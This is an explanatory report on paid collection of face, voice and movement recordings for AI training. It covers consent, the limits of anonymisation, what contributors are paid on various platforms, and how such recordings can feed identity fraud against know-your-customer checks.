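# Consent and payment in the collection of faces, voices and movements for AI training

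## What a face, voice or movement recording contains and how a model uses it

AI developers need recordings of people's faces as they talk and turn, their voices in many languages and their hands as they work. They take much of this material from the web, but they also pay people to talk on camera, read sentences into a phone or wear a camera at work. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes filmed conversations with 4,284 people, whom Meta and its vendors paid for their time in ten American cities. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages, collected from roughly 4,700 speakers. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the San Francisco company Hub Labs paid 12,227 people to film their own work with a phone worn on the head. Developers use this kind of first-person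 footage, called egocentric video, to teach robots how people handle things.

A contributor is a person, paid or unpaid, whose recording enters a training set. An intermediary is a company that collects or resells recordings, operating between contributors and the developer of a model. Criminals buy the same kind of recording to get past identity checks, so the details of a collection also matter to people who didn't sign the contract.

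From here on, this report uses an invented example. An intermediary records 2,000 adults in Kenya, India and the United States for 20 minutes each, or about 667 hours in total. The recordings are for training a talking-avatar model, which is software that makes a picture of a person speak and move. They could also be resold to other buyers. The size is realistic, since *TAVID* (2025), a real model of this type, used about 500 hours of video.

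### Recording, template and synthetic copy

Software can use a camera or microphone recording to compute a string of numbers that summarises what is distinctive about the person. Those numbers are called a biometric template once they are stored for reference. The term comes from *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The guidance is currently under review. To compare a new recording with a template, the software computes the same kind of numbers from the recording and estimates how likely it is that both came from the same person. The result is always an estimate because two captures of a face are never identical, so a threshold determines what counts as a match. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares a face with one template, while a watchlist system compares a face with many.

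The UK's legal definition of biometric data is narrower than the everyday one. The ICO explains that an ordinary photo or a recording of a meeting is personal data but not yet biometric data. It becomes biometric data when somebody applies technical processing that makes unique identification possible, and it falls into the more strictly protected "special category" when unique identification is the purpose. Running face recognition software over the 667 hours in the example would be enough to turn them into biometric data. Definitions differ between countries, and below the term has its wider everyday meaning of data about a person's body or behaviour, such as face, voice, iris or gait, that can identify them.

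A likeness is a person's recognisable face, voice or manner, as used in a picture, a recording or a synthetic copy. The U.S. Copyright Office calls synthetic copies digital replicas, meaning video, images or audio that "realistically but falsely depict an individual" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2024). Making one takes very little material. *Resonant Minds* (2026), a system for conversational avatars, uses a single portrait and 3 to 5 seconds of audio for each face and voice.

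Anyone who holds the recording can therefore make a template or a synthetic copy from it later, without the contributor coming back. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also reconstructed face images from leaked templates, well enough for recognition software to match them to the same people. A company that deletes the videos but keeps the templates still has data that can be used to reconstruct the faces.

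### Why removing the name is not enough

Collectors usually replace names with codes, and some call the result anonymous. Wanzare and colleagues describe their voice recordings as anonymised because an identification number replaces the speaker's details. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, were more candid in the consent form they gave to 200 people before a recorded video call. They told participants that the published data would omit their names but include their faces and voices. A code protects against someone who has only the dataset, but it does little against someone who also has a photo of the person from elsewhere and software to compare the two.

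Disguising the voice is a more serious attempt at hiding who is speaking, but it can fail when an attacker has several recordings of the same person. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) ran recordings of 4,949 speakers through two systems that replace the speaker's voice with another. They then used three speaker-recognition programs to look for each person in pools of 21 to 22,024 known voices. Given one utterance, the programs failed for most speakers. Given five, or about 25 seconds of speech on average, they linked most speakers correctly in all 55 attempts. The test assumes a strong attacker who has trained the program on speech from the same disguising system. A casual snooper would do worse, but a collector who publishes a dataset for years has to plan for strong attackers.

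The collector does not seem able to spot the vulnerable people in advance and leave them out. Across 18 combinations of disguise, attacker and amount of speech, only 5 speakers were always among the easiest to link, while 87% were among the easiest at least once.

*Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed that vocabulary and phrasing in long conversations can also identify a speaker, even when the voice is fully disguised. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the transcript and have a synthetic voice read it. This is reasonable for some uses, but it is useless to an avatar developer, who is paying for the real voice and the face that goes with it. *Target speaker anonymization in multi-speaker recordings* (2025) lists age, health, emotional state, ethnic origin and socioeconomic standing among the other things a voice recording can reveal.

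Egocentric video can identify the wearer even though the camera points away from their face. Hub Labs removes sound and location, and cuts scenes in which its software detects other people's faces, children or readable documents, but the footage still shows the inside of somebody's home or workshop. Each contributor has one code that links all of their episodes, and the catalogue also lists the date, time of day and phone model. Someone who recognises the workshop in one clip can therefore use the code to find the contributor's other episodes.

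### From capture to training

Suppose one of the 2,000 contributors is about to record her 20 minutes in Nairobi. Real collections show roughly what happens next.

In Meta's sessions, two people wearing lapel microphones talk for an hour while a camera films each of them in 4K. A moderator gives them a series of short prompts, one of which asks about a time when somebody criticised the speaker unfairly and how it felt. The recordings therefore contain details of the speakers' lives as well as their faces. Barrington and colleagues used a cheaper method, recording participants through their own webcams in a quiet room, with the face centred and well lit from forehead to neck.

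Uploading recordings is often difficult. The Kenyan project built its own phone app, which measured background noise before accepting a clip. The app crashed often at first and did not run reliably on older budget phones, which shut out some would-be contributors. Poor rural networks also delayed uploads.

Reviewers then check the recordings for quality. In the Kenyan project, they rejected about 1.5% to 5% of read sentences and 6% to 17% of free speech, mostly for noise or poor sound, and the project paid only for validated hours. Projects also check for content that should not be in the file. Meta had more than 14,000 hours of raw footage, too much to watch, so people viewed a 30-second clip from each video while language and video models checked the rest. These checks are rough. In the webcam study, automatic moderation rejected 131 of 263 recordings, 81 of them for personal information,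 although the instructions had warned participants that they would lose their payment if they disclosed any. Human reviewers restored 68 of the 131; the software had, for instance, mistaken the avatar's made-up biography for a real person's. Amirian and colleagues note that the release excludes the footage Hub Labs cut, but it is unclear whether the company still has it.

Labelling adds information that the contributor may never have thought about. Speech is labelled with a transcript. For Meta's dataset, annotators wrote down what they believed a participant was feeling at a given moment and why, and some participants did the same for their own feelings. The dataset also includes personality information for a subset of participants. Software added numerical descriptions of body pose and facial expression.

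Packaging the data as a product means putting the files in a standard format, adding a catalogue, giving each person a code, and splitting the data so that no one appears in both the training and test portions.

The collector then sells or releases the data and loses most of its control over it. Hub Labs automatically approves requests for its dataset and gives it away under a licence that allows any use, including commercial use. The consent form for *HABIT* (2026), a much smaller robotics dataset, includes a warning that nobody can recall copies others have already downloaded. In the invented example, each resale adds a holder whom the contributor in Nairobi has never dealt with.

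The last step is training. Meta's avatar models show quite precisely where the contributor comes in. Let *x* be her real movements during a stretch of conversation, as a list of numbers, and let *ε* be random noise of the same length. The software mixes the two (leaving out a tiny constant):

*x_t* = *t*·*x* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The model receives the mixture and the speech of both people, and predicts the direction from noise to real movement, *x* − *ε*. The error is the squared difference between this prediction and the true value, which is calculated from her recording. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the error small over a huge number of examples. The model can then generate plausible movements from pure noise and new speech. Deleting her recording later does not change the parameters, and a model may also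 retain some examples closely enough to reproduce them (memorisation).

### Four kinds of system

Face recognition models train on several pictures of each of many people, with a code showing which pictures are of the same person. The model learns to compute templates that are close together for the same person and far apart for different people. The speaker-recognition programs of Dufour and colleagues do the equivalent for voices. Neither kind of training requires names, so a "nameless" dataset with one code per contributor already has the labels it needs.

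Speech recognition models learn to turn audio into text from recordings paired with transcripts, and text-to-speech models learn to turn text into audio. Voice cloning is text-to-speech with one more input, a short sample of the voice to imitate. The model learns how speech works in general from contributors' recordings, but the person it later imitates may have contributed nothing to the training data.

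The same split applies to talking avatars. A model learns from the training video how lips, eyes, head and hands move with speech, and a user then supplies a portrait, possibly of somebody else. A contributor to the 667 hours might never see her own face on an avatar, though it is technically possible. Developers also combine video from different sources. *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) used about 3 million clips from public talking-head collections, film and television, and a proprietary set of long conversations.

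*EgoStudy* (2026) distinguishes two things that egocentric video gives a robot: tracked hand movements to imitate, and footage of what an action does to the scene, such as an object moving as a hand grasps it. Human video is attractive because robot demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. *HumanScale* (2026) compared the two at matched scale and found that pretraining on human video led to better performance in unfamiliar conditions, while the gains from robot data levelled off sooner. *EgoScale* (2026) started from 20,854 hours of human video and used only 4 hours of robot data in the next stage. *ZEGO* (2026) cites a technical report in which increasing human video from a thousand to a million hours raised average performance on 14 tasks from 20% to 53%.

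### How paid collection differs from scraping and labelling

*ZEGO* gets its video from the web, which is the main alternative to paying people. Scraping is cheap and can produce large collections. The two-person dialogue part of *SpeakerVid-5M* (2025) holds 1,800 hours of interviews, podcasts, news and similar video, with 16,000 speakers, none of whom made an agreement with the collector. An image's copyright licence covers what the owner of the picture allows, not what the person in it has agreed to. Some developers treat the licence as consent, a confusion that *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) finds common in face recognition. The same survey describes a scraped collection of supposed celebrities that included people who merely had an online presence, and its makers withdrew it. Automatic safeguards are a weak substitute for asking people's permission. In the web-scraped collection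 that *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines, the download script blurs faces by default, but a user can switch the blurring off.

Paid collection at least lets people be asked for consent and refuse. But it also creates a risk that scraping doesn't, because it needs some record that connects real people to recordings. The Kenyan project needed participants' phone and ID numbers to pay them, and many were uneasy about sharing these details, though the project used them only for payment.

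People who sell recordings of their face, voice or movements remain recognisable in them after the work is over. This distinguishes them from labellers, who sell time and judgement by transcribing audio or drawing boxes around objects in other people's recordings. *TEDI* (2025), a checklist for dataset documentation, accordingly has separate questions about the consent of the people in the data and the pay and treatment of data workers. Some people are in both groups, like the Meta participants who labelled their own feelings, and paying them fairly for their hours does not establish their consent.

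### The elements of valid consent

Consent has six requirements, and it may not be valid if any one is missing. The person must have the capacity to make this kind of decision, which a child or a severely confused adult lacks. She must be told who is collecting the recording, what it will contain, who will get it and what could go wrong. She must understand that information, and ticking a box does not show that she does. She must be free to refuse without pressure from an employer, an official or anyone else with power over her. Her agreement must cover a specific purpose, although people disagree about how specific it must be. She must also be able to withdraw by contacting someone who will respond. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) recommends getting explicit, voluntary and informed consent from every identifiable person in a dataset and giving them a way to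 revoke it.

Real collections meet these conditions unevenly. The Kenyan team had approval from an ethics board and a national research permit, and contributors could ask questions before they consented. The webcam study also had ethics approval, but the researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, because they wanted natural reactions. They explained this afterwards, though four in five participants had noticed within ten seconds. The deception was mild, but participants agreed to be recorded without knowing the recording's central feature.

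Hub Labs treated its dataset as a company product rather than a study of human subjects, and the paper reports no ethics review. According to the paper, each contributor agreed that the recordings may be used "to train and evaluate AI and robotics systems". The public licence goes further than that agreement and allows any purpose. The invented intermediary would have the same problem. It can describe the avatar model to its 2,000 contributors in full detail, but as long as resale is unrestricted, it cannot tell them who the later buyers will be or what those buyers will train.

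## Who buys recordings, who supplies them and what they are paid

Recordings are commonly resold without limits, and contributors often get one payment however many buyers follow. The deals on offer in late 2026 fall roughly into four types. App companies buy phone calls and everyday videos, online catalogues in China rent out faces, data companies in India pay people to film chores for robots, and voice actors license synthetic copies of their voices. Nobody seems to have counted earnings across the whole market, so the prices below come from companies, journalists and a handful of contributors.

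### Selling phone calls and videos through an app

Neon, a New York company founded by Alex Kiam, became known in September 2025 for an iPhone app that records users' phone calls. It sells the audio to AI developers. According to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), Neon at launch paid 15 cents a minute if only one person on the call used the app, 30 cents if both did, and at most $30 a day. Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return* reports that it also paid $30 for referring a new user.

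One commenter quoted by Malwarebytes planned to make $900 a month by talking with a friend about "pretend situations" for an hour a day. But at 30 cents a minute, an hour a day would earn $18, or about $540 a month, and making $900 would take 100 minutes a day. Buyers who want natural conversation should also worry about such plans, since paying by the minute rewards any talk at all.

The Neon app ranked No. 476 among social networking apps in the US App Store on 18 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Bizarre app that pays you to share your audio calls*. Within a week it was second in that category and sixth among all apps, and it soon rose to second overall. More than 75,000 people downloaded it in a single day, according to The Free Press Journal's *Viral iPhone App Neon Goes Offline After Major Security Breach*.

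In exchange for payment, users gave Neon a worldwide licence to store, modify, reproduce and distribute their recordings. CyberInsider notes that the licence was irrevocable and that Neon could pass the same rights on to others. Users who deleted the app but kept their accounts open could still be recorded when other Neon users called them.

About a week after the launch, reporters at TechCrunch examined the app's network traffic and found that Neon's servers let any logged-in user access the audio and full transcripts of other people's calls, along with both phone numbers, the time and length of each call and the money it had earned. Neon had promised to strip names and numbers before selling recordings, but its own database still linked each voice to a phone number and a payment. *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (Aiello, 2026) reports that some transcripts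 seemed to come from face-to-face conversations that users had recorded without the other people's knowledge or consent.

Neon took the app offline. In its first email to users, the company said it was adding "extra layers of security" but did not mention the breach. Kiam apologised in a later email and promised to pay users everything they had earned plus a bonus, since they could not cash out during the outage. He has since told Aiello that the company had never paid anyone to test whether an outsider could break in. Neon reviewed the code line by line with outside specialists and relaunched the app in early November 2025. Kiam says it climbed back to third place.

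In March 2026 Neon announced more than $25 million in new funding. It said it had licensed over 400,000 hours of audio to five AI labs since January and had made more than 100,000 payments to users. It now sells recordings of video calls too, and says it records only when everyone on the call is a consenting user. The announcement doesn't name the labs or give a price, and it's unclear whether an hour sold to two labs counts twice, so callers can't work out what share of the sale price they get. AppGoblin's *Neon*, an outside estimate from early 2026, puts the app at about 65,000 monthly users and dates its first release to July 2025, two months before it became popular.

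In its App Store listing, Neon Mobile promises to "anonymize everything" but also says it may collect sensitive information linked to the user's identity.

Kled, a competitor, pays for uploaded photos and videos. *Kled Featured in The Guardian on AI Data Work* (Patel and Agarwal, 2026) describes Jacobus Louw, a 27-year-old in Cape Town who filmed his feet and the pavement on his daily walk. He earned $14, about ten times the South African minimum wage (presumably the hourly one) and enough for half a week's groceries. Over a couple of weeks he made $50, which is little to live on, even though Kled published the post to promote itself. The walking video paid very well, but he evidently didn't find many tasks like it.

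### Renting out a face in China

Micro-dramas are serials made for phones, with episodes a few minutes long. Chinese producers released 430,000 of them in the first eight months of 2026 and made more than 90% with AI, according to figures in Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026). Producers can use software to invent a character's face, or they can base the character on a real person's face. Several companies now run catalogues of real faces, which producers search by age, gender and type.

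The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces* puts the price of a licence at $15 to $700, citing the news site Rest of World. The producer bases a character on the photos, which doesn't have to involve training a model. But Yile Deng, a Beijing lawyer who handles such cases, warns that the platforms can't prevent somebody from training on the images later.

Users earn much less than the advertising suggests. One viral claim promised nearly 2,500 yuan ($370) in three days. Sixth Tone puts ordinary users' earnings at about 100 yuan per short video. At that rate, earning 2,500 yuan would take 25 uses in three days, and more if the platform's cut of about 30% is deducted from the 100 yuan. Some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan, and professional actors may reportedly get up to 10,000 yuan. But many users of three platforms, NCAIGC, Mirafans and ActID, told the newspaper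 Southern Metropolis Daily that they had received nothing.

ActID, in Shenzhen, is the only platform with even rough figures for how many of its people are licensed. About 800 people had registered and about 300 had agreed to license their faces, but two productions had licensed only about ten of them, or roughly 3% of those available, at 99 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) an episode. ActID takes a tenth of the fee, well below the usual cut. Its founder, Liu Xiao, says the platform gives people a chance to be seen by buyers and doesn't guarantee income, which is a fair description of a catalogue but hard to reconcile with advertising about money in three days.

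Performers also deal with producers directly. A casting director offered Dai Zongqi, a working actress backed by a production house, 500 yuan for a year's use of her face. Tang (2026), in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*, reports that unknown faces usually sell for 500 to 1,500 yuan per project, and those of minor actors or influencers for 3,000 to 5,000. Faces cost less in bulk, at 10,000 yuan for 50 (200 yuan each) to use in a single drama with no time limit. By contrast, the retired film star Joey Wang licensed the likeness of her younger self to a game company for three years, for a sum that Chinese media put in seven figures.

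### Filming chores for robots

Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes and washing dishes. Objectways, an AI data company with offices in India and the United States, pays her 250 rupees, just over $2, for each hour of video, so she is presumably not paid for time spent setting up. *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes an app that sounds an alarm when her hands leave the picture.

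Objectways also runs a studio with mock furnished rooms in Karur, Tamil Nadu. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, records about 90 videos a day there, of about four minutes each, or some six hours of footage. When AFP visited, she was repeatedly folding a towel on nearly every part of a bed. AFP doesn't report her wage. After a few thousand hours of filming, the company changes the wallpaper to give clients more varied footage.

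Objectways lists Fortune 500 companies among its clients and uses subcontractors as well as its own staff. One subcontractor, Qanat Consulting Services, has 2,000 contributors and supplies about a dozen larger data firms. A person who records for Qanat may therefore be two or three companies away from whoever uses the recording to train a robot.

### Licensing a professional voice

Victoria Lynn Carroll, a 35-year-old American voiceover artist, has by far the best deal of any contributor described here except the film star. She spent about a day recording for each of two AI copies of her voice and gets a commission whenever somebody uses an AI app with her voice. She now earns more than $4,500 a month from the copies, according to *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026). If that income continued for a year, she would earn more than $54,000 from about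 two days of recording.

Her income may not last, since it depends on users continuing to choose her voice. She is also a single case, picked because she does well, and she has ten years of full-time experience and an acoustically treated room to record in. Royle warns that ordinary people should expect to spend more time and earn much less.

### The prices side by side

| Deal | Payment to the contributor | Where the figure comes from |
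|---|---|---|
| Phone call, both people on Neon (September 2025) | $18 an hour, up to $30 a day | Company rate, in Malwarebytes |
| Phone call, one person on Neon (September 2025) | $9 an hour, up to $30 a day | Company rate, in Malwarebytes |
| Videos of one walk, Kled | $14 for the task | A contributor, in a company post by Patel and Agarwal |
| Chores filmed at home, Objectways | 250 rupees (just over $2) per hour of video | A contributor, in Dawn |
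| Face on ActID | 99–500 yuan ($15–$74) an episode, less a tenth | Press report, in The Next Web |
| Face on New Claw, a platform in Chengdu | At least 500 yuan ($74) per image | Company, in The Next Web |
| Face of an ordinary user, Chinese catalogues generally | About 100 yuan ($15) per short video | Press report, in Sixth Tone |
| Unknown face, licensed directly | 500–1,500 yuan ($74–$222) per project | Press report, in Tang |
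| One of 50 faces sold in bulk | 200 yuan ($30), no time limit | Press report, in Tang |
| Two copies of a professional voice | Over $4,500 a month, by commission | The artist herself, in Royle |

The catalogue prices apply only when somebody picks the face, and for most people nobody has.

The unit of payment greatly affects the cost of a collection. The invented intermediary, with 2,000 contributors and 667 hours of recordings, would pay them roughly $1,400 in total at the Objectways rate. At Neon's higher launch rate, counting one payment per recorded hour, it would pay about $12,000. Paying each person 500 yuan for the use of their likeness would bring the total to $148,000 for the same recordings. Pricing by time and pricing by likeness are both plausible for a talking avatar, because each person's 20 minutes are training footage and also show a face that somebody could copy.

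Carroll's commission and ActID's fee per episode both grow with use, but nothing suggests that Neon's callers or the home recorders in Chennai get more when a second buyer pays for their recordings. Lowy Institute's *Losing face?* makes this point about the Chinese deals, in which a modest one-off fee can cover repeated commercial use while the value stays with AI firms, studios and distributors. In return for its share, the intermediary takes the risk of buying recordings that it may never sell. But a contributor who signs an open-ended licence risks appearing in things she would have refused, and the prices in the table show little sign that anyone pays her for that risk.

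### Why developers pay when they could scrape

One reason is fear of being sued. Christine Li, a model and influencer, recognised herself as a cruel character in an AI micro-drama and told RTÉ that she plans to sue its makers and Hongguo, the ByteDance platform that showed it. The Guangzhou Internet Court has heard about 700 such cases in three years. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled that an unauthorised AI face-swap is unlawful even if the producer later edits the image. Chambers' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, finds that checks on likeness rights and the origin of training data are quickly becoming standard in Chinese entertainment deals.

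Penalties for using someone's likeness without consent can be mild. After a blogger complained that a drama had used his photos for its villain, Hongguo removed the show and barred the producer from uploading new series for 15 days. Paying for recordings doesn't remove the legal risk. Neon's early users could record calls in places where the law requires everyone on the line to agree, and the payment gave them a reason not to ask the other people for consent.

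Buyers also pay for material they can't find. Amber Yang of Lightspeed, one of Neon's investors, says AI companies need voice data and struggle to get enough. She has a financial interest in saying so, but people don't usually post their private phone calls online. ActID's marketing chief says producers of micro-dramas want elderly and unusual faces as well as pretty ones. Tech Brew's *Now available to rent* mentions complaints from viewers that AI characters look alike.

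Paying also lets the buyer decide what is in the recording. Objectways' clients order particular chores, such as making a sandwich, and while the person is still in the kitchen, the app checks that their hands are visible in the recording. A developer who scrapes cooking videos has to take whatever angle the cook chose. Carroll has to talk naturally for hours without "ums", because the model would reproduce them.

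Ordinary people who license their faces have little bargaining power. One director told Rest of World that most AI dramas still use fully synthetic faces, because real ones are optional and cost money. An AI series can cost as little as 200,000 yuan to make, and even the bulk price of 10,000 yuan for 50 faces would be 5% of that budget.

### Why people sell, and why some refuse

Sriramyachandra likes the arrangement. She asks who else would pay her 250 rupees an hour for housework, and says she may get a robot herself one day. Carroll is mostly content too. She is still afraid of training her own replacement, but she was already losing some work to AI voices, and the commission, which she thinks of as retirement money, has made up for the loss.

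Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin, has earned nothing from ActID since she joined in May 2026 and doesn't seem to mind. She wants protection, and expects the platform to flag unauthorised copies of the portrait she has on file and make producers ask permission before using it. That might work for producers who use the platform, but Deng says platforms can't stop face-swapping elsewhere.

Others sell because they have few alternatives. Dai had gone weeks without a job when the offer of 500 yuan arrived. A casting agent in Shanghai advises unknown performers to take the money before more faces enter the market and prices fall further, and established actors to hold back. Xing Tang, a newcomer who works as an extra, is tempted but worries that a cheap licence would leave her with no bargaining power if her career took off. Tech Brew reports that American actors who licensed their faces and voices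 to TikTok's avatar tool for about $500 to $1,000 have since regretted it.

Rani calls her studio job "tolerable", though she feels as if she is always wearing a camera. Ponni, 55, who makes flower garlands by a road in Bengaluru, was also paid to film her work with a phone on her forehead. She expects trouble for the next generation in her line of work. Xu Fang, a 21-year-old model in Shanghai, is suing a fashion brand that he says put his face on products he never modelled. He won't license his face to anyone because he can't know what an AI might later do with it.

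## How paid recordings end up in identity fraud

Xu Fang worries about what somebody might later do with his face. Criminals can already use recordings of strangers to open accounts at the many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that never meet their customers. These companies usually ask a new customer for a picture of an identity document and a short video of their face, a check the industry calls "know your customer", or KYC. Software looks for signs of forgery in the document, compares the face in the video with the photo on the document, and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, for example by asking them to blink or turn their head.

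Identity farming is the business of buying genuine identity documents and matching face or voice recordings from their owners to pass identity checks. According to iProov (2024), a company that sells face verification, forgery detection has no forgery to find in a genuine document, and basic face matching may find a true match in a video of its owner. The test for a live person is harder to pass, especially if it asks for unpredictable movements, but footage of the right person still helps.

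People still pay for real footage, even though some avatar systems need only one portrait and many people have one online. Figures from rejected identity checks may explain why.

### What fraudsters show the camera

Persona, which also sells identity checks, analysed more than 27 million selfie checks from early 2026 that its software had rejected as fraudulent. In about 86%, someone had put an object in front of the camera, such as a mask, a piece of paper or another screen. In the other 14%, someone had replaced the camera's picture with different footage, which the industry calls an injection attack. AI-generated or AI-altered faces appeared in only 23.5% of all attempts. About 2.8 million of the injection attacks (75%) used footage of real people, and 952,000 used AI.

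Persona thinks these attackers may prefer real videos because some checks look specifically for AI. Its product architect, Coco Tang, says many of the videos come from people who were tricked into sharing a selfie, or who took money without fully understanding what was happening. She gives no number, and Persona probably couldn't have one, because a video of a man turning his head looks the same whether he sold it, sent it to a fake employer or lost it in a data breach.

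The count has other weaknesses, most of which Persona admits. It counts attempts, so a single gang with a bot can add hundreds of thousands. It treats every rejection as fraud, although each client decides how strict its checks are. It also leaves out successful attacks. If real footage gets through more often than AI footage, which would be the reason to use it, real people appear in more than 75% of all injections.

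Entrust, another seller of identity checks, found a similar pattern in late 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Biometric Data Farming Operation Uncovered*, deepfakes accounted for 24% of fraudulent attempts to pass checks that involve movement and 5% of attempts to pass simple selfie checks. All of these companies benefit when banks fear fraud, but they have little reason to invent a finding that most attacks are crude.

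### Recordings bought for fraud

The best evidence of a trade in faces is a purchase from an underground site that 404 Media reporters found in 2024. The site sells sets of photos and videos for passing selfie checks. 404 Media's *Inside the Face Fraud Factory* describes one video in which a man in front of a white background blinks slowly and rolls his head in one direction and then the other while funk music plays. He doesn't speak or identify himself, and in the accompanying photos he holds blank pieces of paper.

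Tobias Carroll writes in *Turns Out There's an Illicit Online Market for Faces* that reporters paid about $30 for 80 photos and four videos of one person. The site that sold them also tells buyers if it has sold a face fewer than five times, because a face that many fraudsters have used is more likely to attract attention. Protos' *There's a Russian market selling faces for BTC to bypass KYC* gives a price of $16 for one person's set. SentiLink, a security firm, told 404 Media that the people who make these sets go to places like Serbia and pay somebody $20, or even $5, for a selfie and a video. At those prices, one or two sales cover what that person was paid, and the seller keeps the rest.

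Those sets came with blank paper rather than real documents, so a buyer would presumably have to add a forged one. The collection that iProov reported in December 2024 is more dangerous because it pairs real documents with matching faces. iProov found a dark web group operating in Latin America that had gathered many of these pairs to defeat KYC checks. iProov informed the police there. It had seen similar activity in Eastern Europe but couldn't confirm a link.

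iProov's announcement is careful about where the pairs came from, and says only that people "may have" supplied them in exchange for payment. Its chief scientist, Andrew Newell, then drops the caution and calls it alarming that people are willingly compromising their identities for short-term gain. iProov doesn't say how many people were in the collection, what anybody received or whether a single account was opened with it. The announcement is decent evidence that such a collection exists and weak evidence that its subjects sold themselves.

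A full package of personal details, documents and a video selfie seems to sell for a low price. Persona mentions marketplaces that were selling such packages for $12 in early 2025. In an older case, Trend Micro's *Data Dump with Selfies Found in Russian Dark Web Forum* describes a seller who wanted $70 for one person's documents and selfie. Researchers never found out where that seller got the material, but thought infected phones or badly secured cloud storage were possible sources.

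People sell recordings for fraud, and reporters have bought one of the products. Nobody has a good estimate of the volume. Joseph Cox, who broke the 404 Media story, told Protos that the site he found didn't seem to have a huge number of users, judging by its reviews.

### Offers that pose as AI work

Many people who would refuse to sell their face to a fraudster might well agree to help test software. In November 2026, Life.ru's *«Биометрический скам» за $10* (2026) reported on advertisements in Russian-language chat groups that offered $10 for testing a neural network. Testers only had to show their face to the camera. The report relies on Baza, a Telegram news channel, which says the advertisers may use the faces to register cryptocurrency accounts and move suspicious money through them.

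Anastasia, who lives in Samara, answered one of the ads. A man who called himself the project's operator told her that the developers needed only her facial features to check their algorithms, and that the photos would go no further. She didn't believe him and warned the group's administrator. When other members started asking questions, the advertisers deleted the ads and their messages to her. The deletions look very suspicious, but Anastasia is the only person the report names, and she sent nothing. The report doesn't identify any wallet opened with a tester's face.

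There are similar offers for voice work. Taiwan FactCheck Center looked into a post on the social network Threads that sought people to record audiobooks at home, and judged it a scam. A security expert warned the centre that criminals could use the voice files to train AI and commit further fraud.

A genuine collection can look much like a fraudulent one. Frank on Fraud's *Super Sketchy $7 Gig Recruits People To Send Selfie Videos* examines a "Face Motion Video Project" that pays $7 for videos of people slowly moving their heads in bright light, in a dim room and outdoors. The recruiters particularly want people in India and ask for proof of address. A related voice job pays American speakers $60 for about 300 sentences after an identity check. It excludes residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and Colorado, which have strong laws on biometric data. The blogger suspects fraud because identity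 checks ask for the same head movements as the video project.

But the companies behind the ads appear to be real, and he concedes that they may be building software to detect fake selfies. An honest company might also avoid those four states to reduce its risk of being sued. The application form asked him whether he owned a headband for mounting a phone. A headband doesn't help with an identity check but is standard equipment for filming chores to train robots, which makes an ordinary data business more likely. Recruits must be adults and sign a consent form, but neither requirement shows whether a company is honest. A contributor reading the ad has no good way to tell which kind of company placed it.

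Police have documented fake jobs much better than fake AI projects. LKA NRW, the criminal police office of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, describes fake employers who ask applicants to confirm their identity in a video call with a bank. They say the bank account is only for identification and will be deleted. But they have already applied for it in the applicant's name with their own contact details, and they control it once she passes the check. She hands over no recording, and the check works as the bank intended, with the right person live on camera. IC3's *Cyber Criminals Use Fake Job Listings To Target Applicants' Personally Identifiable Information*, a warning from the FBI's complaint centre, also covers fake employers who open accounts with applicants' details. Criminals could easily present such a job as AI training, and the Russian ads look like an attempt to do so.

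Another job, "AI face model", involves no AI training despite its name. In March 2026 WIRED reported that criminals recruit these models for scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) summarises the report. The models are real people who make around a hundred video calls a day to the targets of romance and investment scams, while software changes their faces to match the invented person in the chat messages. One applicant, a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel, said she had a year's experience and asked for $7,000 a month. She was selling her live performance rather than a recording, to deceive people rather than a bank's software. Many of the compounds' chat workers are trafficking victims held by force, so an applicant who misreads the advertisement could lose her freedom as well as control of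 her likeness.

### Training recordings that leak or are resold

There seems to be no public case of criminals using recordings from an AI training dataset to pass an identity check, but such a case could easily go unnoticed. A bank that discovers a fraudulent account has a video of a face but usually can't find out where the video came from.

Recordings can leak, as the security flaw at Neon showed. A more worrying example is Mercor, a $10 billion company that recruits experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ posted samples of what it said was stolen data, including two videos that seemed to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

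*USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices* (Bindley, 2026) reports that contractors have filed at least seven class actions against the company, and lists recorded job interviews and facial biometric data among the material allegedly exposed in its data breach. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page about the litigation by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint that puts the video and identity-check files at about 3 terabytes, including interviews and government identity documents. If the complaint is right, the thieves took faces together with matching documents, which is what identity farmers pay for. The interviews were recorded for hiring, however, not for a training set, and neither source mentions a fraud committed with the files.

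In the largest police case, police in Qingdao, China, broke up a network that had used AI to make more than 50,000 moving face videos so that fraudsters could register accounts. The source of the personal data behind the videos is uncertain. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) attributes the operation to illegal trading in personal data but does not link the data to any AI company.

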